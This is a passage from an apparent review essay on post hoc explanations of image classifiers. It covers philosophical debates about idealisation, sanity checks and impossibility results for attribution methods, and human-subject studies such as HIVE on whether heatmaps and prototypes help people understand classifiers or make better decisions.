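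Dropping the demand for truth does little to strengthen the case for heatmaps. Páez thinks that heatmaps and LIME give only functional understanding, which he considers too limited because it gives no assurance that the classifier will work on new kinds of data and does not help settle who is responsible for a harmful mistake. He prefers interpretative models, which are simpler stand-ins for the network, such as decision trees. He thinks these should be as faithful to the network as possible and that their limits should be fully disclosed.

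He also denies that changing an input and watching the output counts as real counterfactual reasoning, because it supports only weak generalisations. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that tinkering with a system is an obvious way to learn about its causes. An engineer who removes the snow from hundreds of photographs and sees the label change from "wolf" to "husky" has good evidence that the snow caused the "wolf" label, even without knowing which filters were involved.

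### Explanations as idealised models

Physicists often treat the molecules of a gas as points that do not attract each other. This is false of every gas, but the pressures they calculate are close to the real ones unless the gas is very dense or cold. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, calls such intentional distortions idealisations. She answers Rudin by pointing out that they are common in the natural sciences, where strict truth has not been required, and she wants to separate them from explanations that deceive.

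Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, applies the comparison to LIME. He describes a post hoc explanation as a model of a model. LIME treats each superpixel as if it added a fixed amount to the probability of a class. This simplification is false, because networks combine regions in more complicated ways, but it may still help a person see which regions made a difference. Fleisher concludes that an explanation can give adequate understanding without matching the network perfectly or computing its answers in a similar way.

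One objection is that the false part of an idealisation is only a convenience, and all the understanding comes from the true part. If so, people learn from LIME's weighted sum only when the snow really did affect the classifier's output. This dispute matters little for choosing an explanation method, because neither side would accept an explanation that was wrong about the snow's effect.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues for "bounded factivity", meaning that an explanation should be true within openly stated limits. It replies to Rudin that a readable classifier is itself a simplified picture of the world, so anyone who accepts its imperfect match with the world should be willing to accept an explanation's imperfect match with a network. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the fact that a post hoc explanation adds a second imperfect match to the first. When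 something looks wrong, a person may not know whether the explanation or the network is at fault.

Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanations of a classifier drew the researchers' attention to fat cells. They then measured the distance from these cells to the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin, and found that it was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. This is a good example of an explanation suggesting a hypothesis that researchers can test. But the measurements would have supported the finding about fat cells even if the explanations had misrepresented the classifier. The study therefore shows that post hoc explanations can be useful in science, as Oh and Jin also accept, but it doesn't show that these explanations were true to the classifier.

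Oh acknowledges that bounded factivity is still a philosophical idea without measurable criteria. He does not specify how narrow the limits must be or how to measure faithfulness when the aim is to understand the tissue.

### Possible and actual reasons

In earlier work, which Oh summarises, Sullivan distinguishes two kinds of explanation that a model can give of the world. A how-possibly explanation describes what could produce a phenomenon, and a how-actually explanation describes what does produce it. If a network identifies skin cancer from the edges of a lesion, this suggests that ragged edges could be a sign of the disease. Clinical evidence about the edges of cancerous lesions would turn the suggestion into a how-actually explanation. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and thinks it limits what people can understand through a network more than the network's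 opacity does.

This view rests on Sullivan's comparison of networks to toy models, which scientists build to show how something might work. Jensen (2026) questions that comparison in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* and treats networks as phenomenological models, which describe how observations go together without describing a mechanism. If she is right, a network that links ragged edges with cancer describes a pattern and may not show even a possible way that the disease produces them.

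Sullivan's distinction is about classifiers and the world, but it also applies to explanations and classifiers. A heatmap that is bright over the snow gives a possible reason for the label "wolf". To test whether it is the actual reason, someone can remove the snow from the image and run the classifier again. A wrong heatmap does little harm if someone runs this test, because the result reveals the error. The danger is that a viewer will assume the snow is the actual reason without testing it.

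### Scrambling the weights and the labels

An explanation can be an idealisation of a classifier only if it depends on that classifier. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this dependence by scrambling a network's weights. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM both failed the test. Scrambling only a single layer gave similar results.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were harder to classify, because their maps kept the outline of the object but not the pattern of positive and negative values. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, which preserves the outline. Take three pixels from a white digit on a black background, with values of 0, 1 and 1. Suppose their gradients are 3, 2 and −1 in the trained network and −2, −1 and 4 in the scrambled one. Gradient × input then gives

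(0, 2, −1) for the trained network  and  (0, −1, 4) for the scrambled one

The numbers in the two maps have little in common, but in both the background is blank and the stroke of the digit is coloured, so a person looking at either map would see the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those images. It could only have done this by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If a heatmap explains how a digit's shape leads to its label, it should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

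| Method | After scrambling the weights | After scrambling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected patches |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Signs changed, outline remained | Signs changed, outline remained |
| Guided Backpropagation | Did not change | Changed somewhat, but still highlighted most of the digit |

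A network that memorises images of digits still has to use the digits, so a map that highlights the digit may be correct both for that network and for one that has learned to recognise digits. But the two networks have learned very different things, so a viewer who could mistake one network's map for the other's has not learned much about either network.

Critics replied that the results depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out, for example, that a photograph of one bird and little else can confound the test, because any map is likely to show the bird. The paper therefore used images with two objects and trained separate networks to label one or the other. The maps from both the gradient method and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object the network was trained to label, and they looked different from the maps for an untrained network. This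 version of the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

This is a good reply to the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the classifier. It helps less with an ordinary photograph of a bird, for which the method gives almost the same picture whether or not the network has learned anything. Passing the test also proves little, since any arbitrary calculation that used the weights would pass, but researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* measured the change in its heatmaps in two ways, and the scrambled maps were more similar to the originals on one measure than on the other, so how much a map appears to have changed depends partly on the measure used.

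### What an attribution leaves open

A heatmap can depend on the classifier and still not answer the viewer's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this for a class of attribution methods. The best-known examples are Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values.

One property is completeness. The attributions φ of all the features must add up to the difference between the score for the image and the average score over a baseline:

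φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The baseline is usually a blank image for Integrated Gradients and the training data for SHAP. The other property is linearity, which means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution must depend only on its own function.

The theorem is about small changes to a feature. For instance, an engineer may want to know whether making a watermark slightly brighter would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose the score f depends only on the watermark's brightness, which is 0.5 in the image and 0 (black) in the baseline. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(0.5) − f(0). Here are four possible classifiers, whose scores change linearly between the brightness levels shown.

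| Classifier | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

The watermark has an attribution of 0.5 in classifiers A, B and C, but making it slightly brighter raises the score in A, lowers it in B and leaves it unchanged in C. Classifiers A and D behave identically when the watermark's brightness is between 0.4 and 0.6, yet their attributions differ.

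The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the engineer is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible classifiers includes ones that behave in any chosen way near the image and differently elsewhere, as B and D do. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet the second assumption. Classifiers that are weighted sums do not, and for them the attributions give the right answer.

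Now let someone use the attribution, in any way they like, to decide whether the classifier behaves in one way near the image or in another. Specificity is their lowest chance of being right about any classifier that behaves in the first way, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No use of the attribution is guaranteed to beat a coin toss, as the table shows. A person who sees 0.5 and answers "brightening raises the score" with probability q is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q. These probabilities sum to 1, as they do for a coin toss (½ + ½). The general proof also keeps the classifier's behaviour near the image fixed and changes it elsewhere until the attribution has the desired value.

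The theorem does not apply to plain gradients. At a brightness of 0.5, the gradient is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients are always reliable for small enough changes. But the gradient is also 1 for D, so an engineer can't use it to predict what would happen if someone blacked out the watermark. The score would fall by 0.5 in A and stay the same in D, which matches the attributions of 0.5 and 0. All the attributions in the table are therefore true, but it is a mistake to use them to answer a question about small changes. They are even harder to interpret when there are many features, because the method takes the joint effect of replacing every feature at once and divides it among them.

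The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce classifiers like B and D. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for one family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the score at least a quarter of the time. They also tested Integrated Gradients and SHAP on trained networks, using three sets of small images. Both methods did about as well as guessing at predicting whether brightening a sampled pixel would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel.

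On these images, however, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did too, and the theorem covers none of them. The experiment also tested inferences about single pixels, but people don't use heatmaps to learn about single pixels. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment does not show how often people would draw the wrong conclusion about a region such as a patch of snow.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the classifier directly. An engineer can change the feature at random n times, within a distance δ of its present value, and check whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, the chance of detecting a dependence of at least that size is

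1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five tries give a chance of about 92%. The number of tries needed rises steeply with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, it takes roughly 20,000 tries to get a chance above 90%. The engineer also has to know which pixels to change, and so must already suspect the watermark.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

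Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody already knows about. Working with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To establish which classifiers relied on a shortcut, they added the shortcuts to images from other classes. They counted a classifier as flawed if a shortcut moved more than 85% of these images into the class that carried it in training, and as sound if every shortcut moved fewer than 10%.

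The heatmaps were compared using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the hand X-rays with the hospital tag.

| Comparison | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed classifier's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
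| Sound classifier's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and sound classifiers' maps of an image without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the tag was in the image, all four methods highlighted it for the flawed classifier, and almost as strongly for the sound one. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on it. Despite its poor results in the scrambling tests, Guided Backpropagation scored highest both for finding the tag and for highlighting it when the classifier did not rely on it.

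The last row concerns an engineer who has only clean images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. This is clear for Guided Backpropagation, because the two classifiers' maps are hard to tell apart. The other methods' maps did differ, but an engineer rarely has a sound classifier to compare with, and the fact that a map would look different for another network doesn't show what is wrong with this one.

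The heatmaps did not reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone supplied them as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms, but it also missed the blur.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for the flawed classifier.

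| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those given both TCAV and a warning rejected the classifier. The students in LIME's study were much better at noticing that the classifier relied on snow, but their task was easier because they saw two of its mistakes that pointed to this.

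*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to measure this effectiveness and compare it across all types of explanation. Both papers could be right, because the explanations of flawed classifiers may differ systematically from those of sound ones even if a person cannot see the flaw in any single explanation.

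### Which falsehoods do harm

Páez borrows a test from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A model is "true enough" if it is approximately true, if it is wrong only in irrelevant respects, or if it fails only in cases that nobody cares about. Whether a model passes depends on what someone wants to know.

LIME's weighted sum shows how much the question matters. Suppose a classifier outputs "wolf" with a probability of 1 if it finds either snow or a pale sky, and 0 if it finds neither. Fitted equally to all four combinations of visible and hidden regions, the weighted sum is

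probability of "wolf" = 0.25 + 0.5 × snow + 0.5 × sky

where a region counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if LIME has greyed it out. For a person who wants to know which regions the classifier uses, this is true enough. But for a photograph with both snow and a pale sky, it implies that hiding the snow would lower the probability by 0.5, when in fact nothing would change. The same simplification is harmless for one question and gives the wrong answer to the other.

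Some of the technical results reveal worse problems than simplification. If a heatmap of an ordinary photograph looks the same after someone has destroyed everything the network learned, it contains nothing the network learned and so can't be a simplification of it. A heatmap that highlights a hospital tag when the classifier ignores the tag is wrong about the central claim. Páez and Oh have no reason to defend either heatmap, since they both require explanations to represent the network closely enough for the purpose.

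The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is different because it shows that people draw conclusions that do not follow from the attributions, without showing that the attributions are false. Oh takes this as support for methods designed for a particular task, and Bilodeau and colleagues likewise advise researchers to define the task before choosing a method.

Scientists also know roughly where their idealisations fail. A physicist will not use the simple gas law for a gas that is about to turn liquid, but a doctor looking at a heatmap usually has no such warning. This lack of warning is the strongest part of Rudin's argument about the 10% of cases, and it does not depend on her claim that every explanation must be wrong. An explanation that was wrong on a known 10% of images could still be usable. A general guarantee of faithfulness is unlikely, though. Oh cites mathematical results from 2024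 and 2025 which indicate that, for most complex models, finding explanations that are both readable and faithful takes an impractical amount of computation. Engineers can still test a single explanation by removing the snow from the image.

The readable classifiers that Rudin prefers solve only part of this problem for images, because people can misread ProtoPNet's matches even though its sums are exact. Colin and colleagues found that a more faithful heatmap does not necessarily help people more.

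## Whether people can tell that they have understood, and decide better

Most users can't test an explanation by altering the image and running the classifier again, so they have to judge it by whether it makes sense to them. That works only if people who feel they understand a classification usually do. Experiments suggest that this feeling is unreliable, and some researchers prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people make better decisions.

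### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four methods on 950 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, 50 in each of 19 studies. (This is not the Kim who developed TCAV.) The methods were Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, BagNet and ProtoTree. BagNet scores small regions of an image separately and adds up the scores to classify it, so its heatmaps show exactly what it added. ProtoTree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about whether the image contains a given prototype.

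To make people rely on the explanations rather than on what they already knew, the researchers hid the class names and used mostly photographs of birds from 200 species, which few people can tell apart. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. These are the results for birds.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
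|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |

When people saw Grad-CAM explanations, they believed right predictions only five percentage points more often than wrong ones. ProtoPNet produced the largest difference, about 20 points. When two studies with everyday objects are included, people found about 60% of the explanations of wrong predictions convincing.

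Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust a classifier even when it is wrong. The results don't quite show that, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. With the names hidden, such a group would have had almost no information to judge by, but its answers would have shown whether people tend to say "correct" even without explanations. People did miss most of the classifiers' mistakes despite having the explanations.

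In the distinction task, participants saw four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different class, and had to pick the one for the correct class. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%. Kim and colleagues summarise the participants' accuracy as 40%, but it ranged from 26% to 71%, depending on the method, the images and whether the classifier was right. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also asked participants which class the classifier had chosen.

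| Birds | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right: people found the correct species | 71.2% | 45.6% |
| Classifier right: people found the classifier's choice | 69.2% | 50.4% |
| Classifier wrong: people found the correct species | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Classifier wrong: people found the classifier's choice | 53.6% | 30.0% |

When the classifier was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM's heatmaps identified its choice more than half the time, but they identified the correct species only about as often as they would have by guessing. BagNet always picks the class whose heatmap has the most red, but people still struggled to identify its choice, probably because the four heatmaps looked so similar.

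On photographs that the classifiers got right, people scored 54.5% with ProtoPNet's explanations and 33.8% with ProtoTree's. They understood how a decision tree works, correctly answering 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree, so confusion about trees does not explain the low ProtoTree score. But they could not tell whether the steps in ProtoTree's own explanations were sound. When they had to find the first step they disagreed with, they judged ProtoTree's predictions correctly only 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would give.

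### A dispute about prototypes

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that HIVE is a poor test of classifiers that use prototypes. HIVE covered only two such classifiers, on one set of images. It asked people for finely graded ratings, although people may disagree about what each grade means. It marked prototypes with rectangles, which can include areas the classifier ignored. It also grouped the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores that the classifier combines.

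The last objection is the most serious, but a full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights, and Kim and colleagues simplified it after pilot studies. If people can read an explanation only after someone has removed the numbers, that is a problem with the explanation itself.

Davoodi and colleagues ran their own experiments with six prototype classifiers, on photographs of birds, cars, and cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They showed people two examples at a time and asked them to choose the better one, both or neither, rather than rate them on a scale. People first judged whether each prototype marked a relevant part of the subject, then whether the region it matched in a new photograph showed the same thing. Finally, they guessed the classifier's answer from its ten strongest matches. The table shows four of the six classifiers.

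| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | TesNet | ProtoPool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes that people found acceptable | 65.5% | 89.6% | 95.2% | 61.1% |
| Matches that people found similar | 40.4% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 31.7% |
| Classifier's answers that people guessed | 96.0% | Not tested | 92.9% | 48.8% |

Even TesNet, the best of the six, produced matches that looked wrong to people more than half the time. This supports HIVE, which found almost no correlation (0.06) between people's similarity ratings and ProtoTree's. Davoodi and colleagues have a good explanation for the mismatch, which is that a classifier only has to separate the classes. A photograph of a fox can match the fox prototype poorly as long as it matches the wolf prototype even worse. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on seven kinds of animal with only seven prototypes, although the matches looked little like those prototypes.

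The 96% for ProtoPNet came from a much easier task than HIVE's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Each prototype came with a class number and a confidence level, and participants guessed which number the classifier had chosen. If eight of the ten prototypes belong to class 12, anyone can guess 12 without looking at the pictures. The researchers also used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the classifier's answer. Ten prototypes were enough for only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions about birds. Participants did not have to say whether the classifier was right. People can apparently see how the matches add up to an answer without being able to judge either the matches or the answer.

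### The feeling of understanding

Kim and colleagues also asked participants three times how well they understood the method, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average rating was 3.7 after the introduction, 3.8 after the task and 3.5 after participants learned their scores. Participants had not noticed during the task how badly they were doing. Several said they had expected a better score, and none said they had expected a worse one.

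The drop is statistically significant but small, and it may partly reflect disappointment. Someone could have understood a heatmap and still scored badly because it didn't contain the answer. The averages also don't show whether the people who rated their understanding highest did better than the rest.

Psychologists call a similar effect the illusion of explanatory depth. Many people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people without technical training who used explanations of a program's predictions. They studied 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers without a moderator. Participants felt they understood the program less well once the researchers examined their understanding.

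Chromik and colleagues used SHAP values in a spreadsheet-like display, not images. Heatmaps might produce a stronger illusion of understanding, if Leavitt and Morcos are right about vivid graphics, or a weaker one, because a bright patch on a flag or a leaf can leave people openly puzzled.

People value explanations even when the explanations have not helped them. At the end of each HIVE study, after learning their scores, participants said how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2% for medium-risk uses such as grocery checkouts, and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. This preference could be sensible if they wanted to investigate mistakes afterwards. But if they expected explanations to help them catch mistakes as they happened, they would be giving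 up accuracy for help they had not received in the study.

### Explanations that people can manipulate

People might notice gaps in their understanding sooner if they could experiment with an explanation. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) tried this with 24 people who had different levels of experience with birds and machine learning. In sessions of about 90 minutes, each person used 12 mock-up explanations of bird classifications: heatmaps, lists of concepts and prototypes, each in one static and three interactive versions. One interactive version had a slider that hid the less important parts, another had an overlay that named the part of the bird under the cursor, and the third had menus that changed the bird itself, for example from red wings to blue.

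The menus offered two choices for each of six parts of the bird, so there were 64 possible birds. Half the participants found this overwhelming, partly because several things could change at once. To deal with this, participants in 61 of the 72 trials with the menus changed one part and restored it before trying another. Twenty people found the menus useful for understanding the classifier's reasoning, and six used them to correct a misreading of the static lists of concepts.

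Participants nevertheless preferred the overlays to the menus, and their ratings of how well they understood the classifier did not differ significantly between the four versions. The most informative version may also have been the most tiring, and people may have judged it on that basis. The study can't settle this because it used mock-ups and measured opinions instead of testing whether participants could predict what a classifier would do or spot its mistakes. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that interaction could worsen confirmation bias, since users can keep editing the picture until the explanation fits what they already believed.

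### Doing worse than the classifier alone

If feelings are a poor guide, researchers can measure whether people's decisions improve. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had people decide whether a classifier's labels were right. Overall, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. For dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart than everyday objects, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. The automatic scores used to rank heatmaps also correlated poorly with how well people did. Kim and colleagues found the same with three measures of how well Grad-CAM's heatmaps located the object.

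It may seem odd that adding a person and an explanation can make things worse, but HIVE's figures for ProtoPNet show how it could happen. People believed 73.2% of its right predictions and correctly rejected 46.4% of its wrong ones. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and people judge it in the same way, they will be right in

0.8 × 73.2% + 0.2 × 46.4% ≈ 68%

of cases. Someone who accepted every prediction without looking at an explanation would be right in 80%. At these rates, people do better than blind acceptance only if the classifier's accuracy is below about 63%. In practice, people who knew that a classifier was accurate would probably reject fewer of its predictions, so the loss might be smaller. Some of the loss that Nguyen and colleagues found may also come from involving a person at all and not from the heatmaps, since the comparison was with the classifier alone.

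Results from other fields are similar. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which found that explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions. The meta-analysis covers 106 experiments, as MIT Sloan reports, not "370 studies" as the citing paper says. The 370 are effect sizes, about 3.5 per experiment on average, so the evidence is broad but much less so than 370 separate studies would be.

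Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Working together helped when people alone were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI alone was better. This fits the calculation for ProtoPNet, where a person's judgement helps only if the classifier is weak enough.

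*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer analysis that uses AI agents to find and read papers, reports a seemingly more favourable result. In its latest run, which covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, combinations did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. The two results are compatible because they use different comparisons. If a doctor alone is right 70% of the time, a program 85% and the two together 80%, the combination does better than the doctor but worse than the program. Neither average measures the effect of explanations, and both cover many tasks besides classifying images. The finding that Guo and colleagues cite is only that explanations brought no significant improvement, which could mean that they help with some tasks and do harm in others.

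### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues think researchers should choose a decision first and value an explanation by how much it improves that decision. They treat faithfulness and people's ability to predict what a classifier will do as stand-ins for that improvement. They define a decision by the possible states of the world, how likely each state is, the available actions, and the value of each action in each state. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.5.

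They then prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the image and the classifier's prediction gains nothing from an explanation. A program computes the explanation from the image and the prediction, so the explanation can't contain anything about the patient that was not already there:

P(disease | image, prediction, explanation) = P(disease | image, prediction)

Suppose a doctor uses a classifier that predicts "disease" for two equally common kinds of scan. In the first kind, the lungs are cloudy and 80% of patients have the disease. In the second, the classifier has responded to a side marker and only 10% have it. The heatmap is bright over the lungs in the first kind and over the marker in the second.

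| | Without the heatmap | With the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Doctor who can't tell the two kinds apart | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The ideal reasoner orders a biopsy for the first kind, which is worth 0.8 on average, and does nothing for the second, which is worth 0.5. The average across both kinds is 0.65, and the heatmap can't raise it. For the doctor, 45% of all these patients have the disease, so a biopsy is worth 0.45 and doing nothing, at 0.5, is better. If she knows what the two heatmaps mean, she can do as well as the ideal reasoner.

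Any benefit of an explanation for this kind of decision must therefore come from human limits. People may miss something in an image, not know what it signifies, or hold the right beliefs and still choose the wrong action. Guo and colleagues say that offering people an explanation assumes they are irrational. The word is harsh, because their ideal reasoner knows in advance how likely the disease is for every possible scan, which even a perfectly rational doctor does not know.

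The proof also depends on what the decision is about. Suppose an engineer has one of two networks but doesn't know which. One relies on snow and the other on the animal, and both would label a given photograph "wolf". Their faithful heatmaps would differ, so even an ideal reasoner would need the heatmap to tell which network it was. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers explanations that depend only on the image and the prediction. But it means that explanations can help more with decisions about the classifier than with decisions about the patient.

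One decision of this kind, studied by Guo and colleagues, is whether a text classifier's training data included toxic comments. Explanations that listed three of the classifier's internal features contained nearly all the information needed, but a language model standing in for a person used little of it. Its accuracy rose by two percentage points with three features and by four points with five features.

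### What a change in decisions can show

Guo and colleagues interpret an experiment by comparing three quantities: how much perfect use of the available information could improve a decision, how much of that improvement is still available when people decide unaided, and how much people actually improve with the explanation. A small improvement could be most of what was still available or only a fraction of it.

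They applied this to two earlier experiments with text. In the first, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost nothing to what people could already tell, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points. A researcher who had made this comparison first could have predicted the result. In the second, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 points, showing them similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting words at random raised it by 7.

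The random highlights had nothing to do with the program's reasons, so people can't have learned those reasons from them. The highlights may have made people read more carefully, or trust the program more when it happened to be right. This is a problem for judging explanations only by decisions, because a better decision doesn't show that anyone understood the program. Before crediting an improvement to the content of an explanation, researchers need a control such as random highlights, or the maps that Colin and colleagues computed without using the classifier.

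Guo and colleagues also used chest X-rays to estimate what explanations could offer a doctor. Perfect use of the scans and other patient data would raise the value of the biopsy decision by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what a doctor could achieve without them. On their own, similar cases from the dataset contained more useful information than LIME or SHAP, which fits the result of Nguyen and colleagues, but all the explanations contained much less than the patient data. The human decisions in this example came from rules applied to written radiology reports. No radiologist saw an explanation, so the figures estimate the possible gain, not whether radiologists would achieve it.

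### Understanding without a better decision

An explanation that fails to improve people's decisions may still have helped them understand the classifier. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) separate three things a person might understand: the true class, the classifier's output, and whether the classifier is wrong. They prove that an explanation can help someone who knows nothing about the subject predict the output. Once that person has seen the predicted label, however, the explanation can't help them find the true class or spot a mistake unless they have some knowledge of their own.

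Their example is an alien who can't read and has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the program connects this string of shapes with the label "sports", but can't tell whether that connection is sensible. The students in LIME's study could judge whether snow was a sensible cue because they knew about wolves.

This casts doubt on part of HIVE's design. Kim and colleagues chose unfamiliar birds and hid the names so that people could not use prior knowledge, but people need that knowledge to recognise a bad reason. Their participants were in nearly the same position as the alien. The theorem doesn't apply exactly, because the participants saw four explanations and no labels, but the results for Grad-CAM look much like what one would expect from it. When the classifier was wrong, people often identified its choice but not the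 right bird.

Explanations can also fail to improve decisions because people already know the answer. Someone who can tell an acoustic guitar from an electric one doesn't need an explanation of Inception's mistake to name the instrument. They may still learn from it that the fretboard misled the network, but a test based on naming the instrument would give the explanation a value of zero.

Specialists should have an advantage over crowd workers because they know which features are good evidence. The doctor's response to TCAV's results for eye scans is encouraging, but one comment doesn't show that diagnoses improved. Kim and colleagues say an ideal study would involve experts working on a real task. Panigrahi and colleagues recruited experienced birders, but don't know whether their findings would apply to medicine.

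Expert knowledge can mislead too. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, people agreed with a prediction more often when its explanation matched their intuitions, which helps only if those intuitions are right. In one set of hotel reviews, for example, the word "Chicago" was evidence that a review was fake, because the people who wrote the fakes were describing Chicago hotels and gave few specific details. Most readers would dismiss that evidence. A radiologist might likewise reject a correct diagnosis because the heatmap highlights an unfamiliar sign, or accept a wrong one because it highlights a familiar place. A trial with radiologists would need a group that sees the predictions without explanations, and a separate test of whether the radiologists can predict the classifier's output.

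Guo and colleagues could answer that the examples of understanding without better decisions test the wrong decision. Their framework also covers a developer who uses explanations to repair a classifier, with the repaired classifier's accuracy as the measure of success. Learning about the fretboard would then have value if it led to better training images. This is a good answer for engineers, and it narrows the disagreement. It doesn't cover people who have nothing to decide and want to know why their photograph got its label. Testing whether they can predict the classifier's labels comes closer to what they asked for, and the people who identified Grad-CAM's wrong choices would get some credit on that test.
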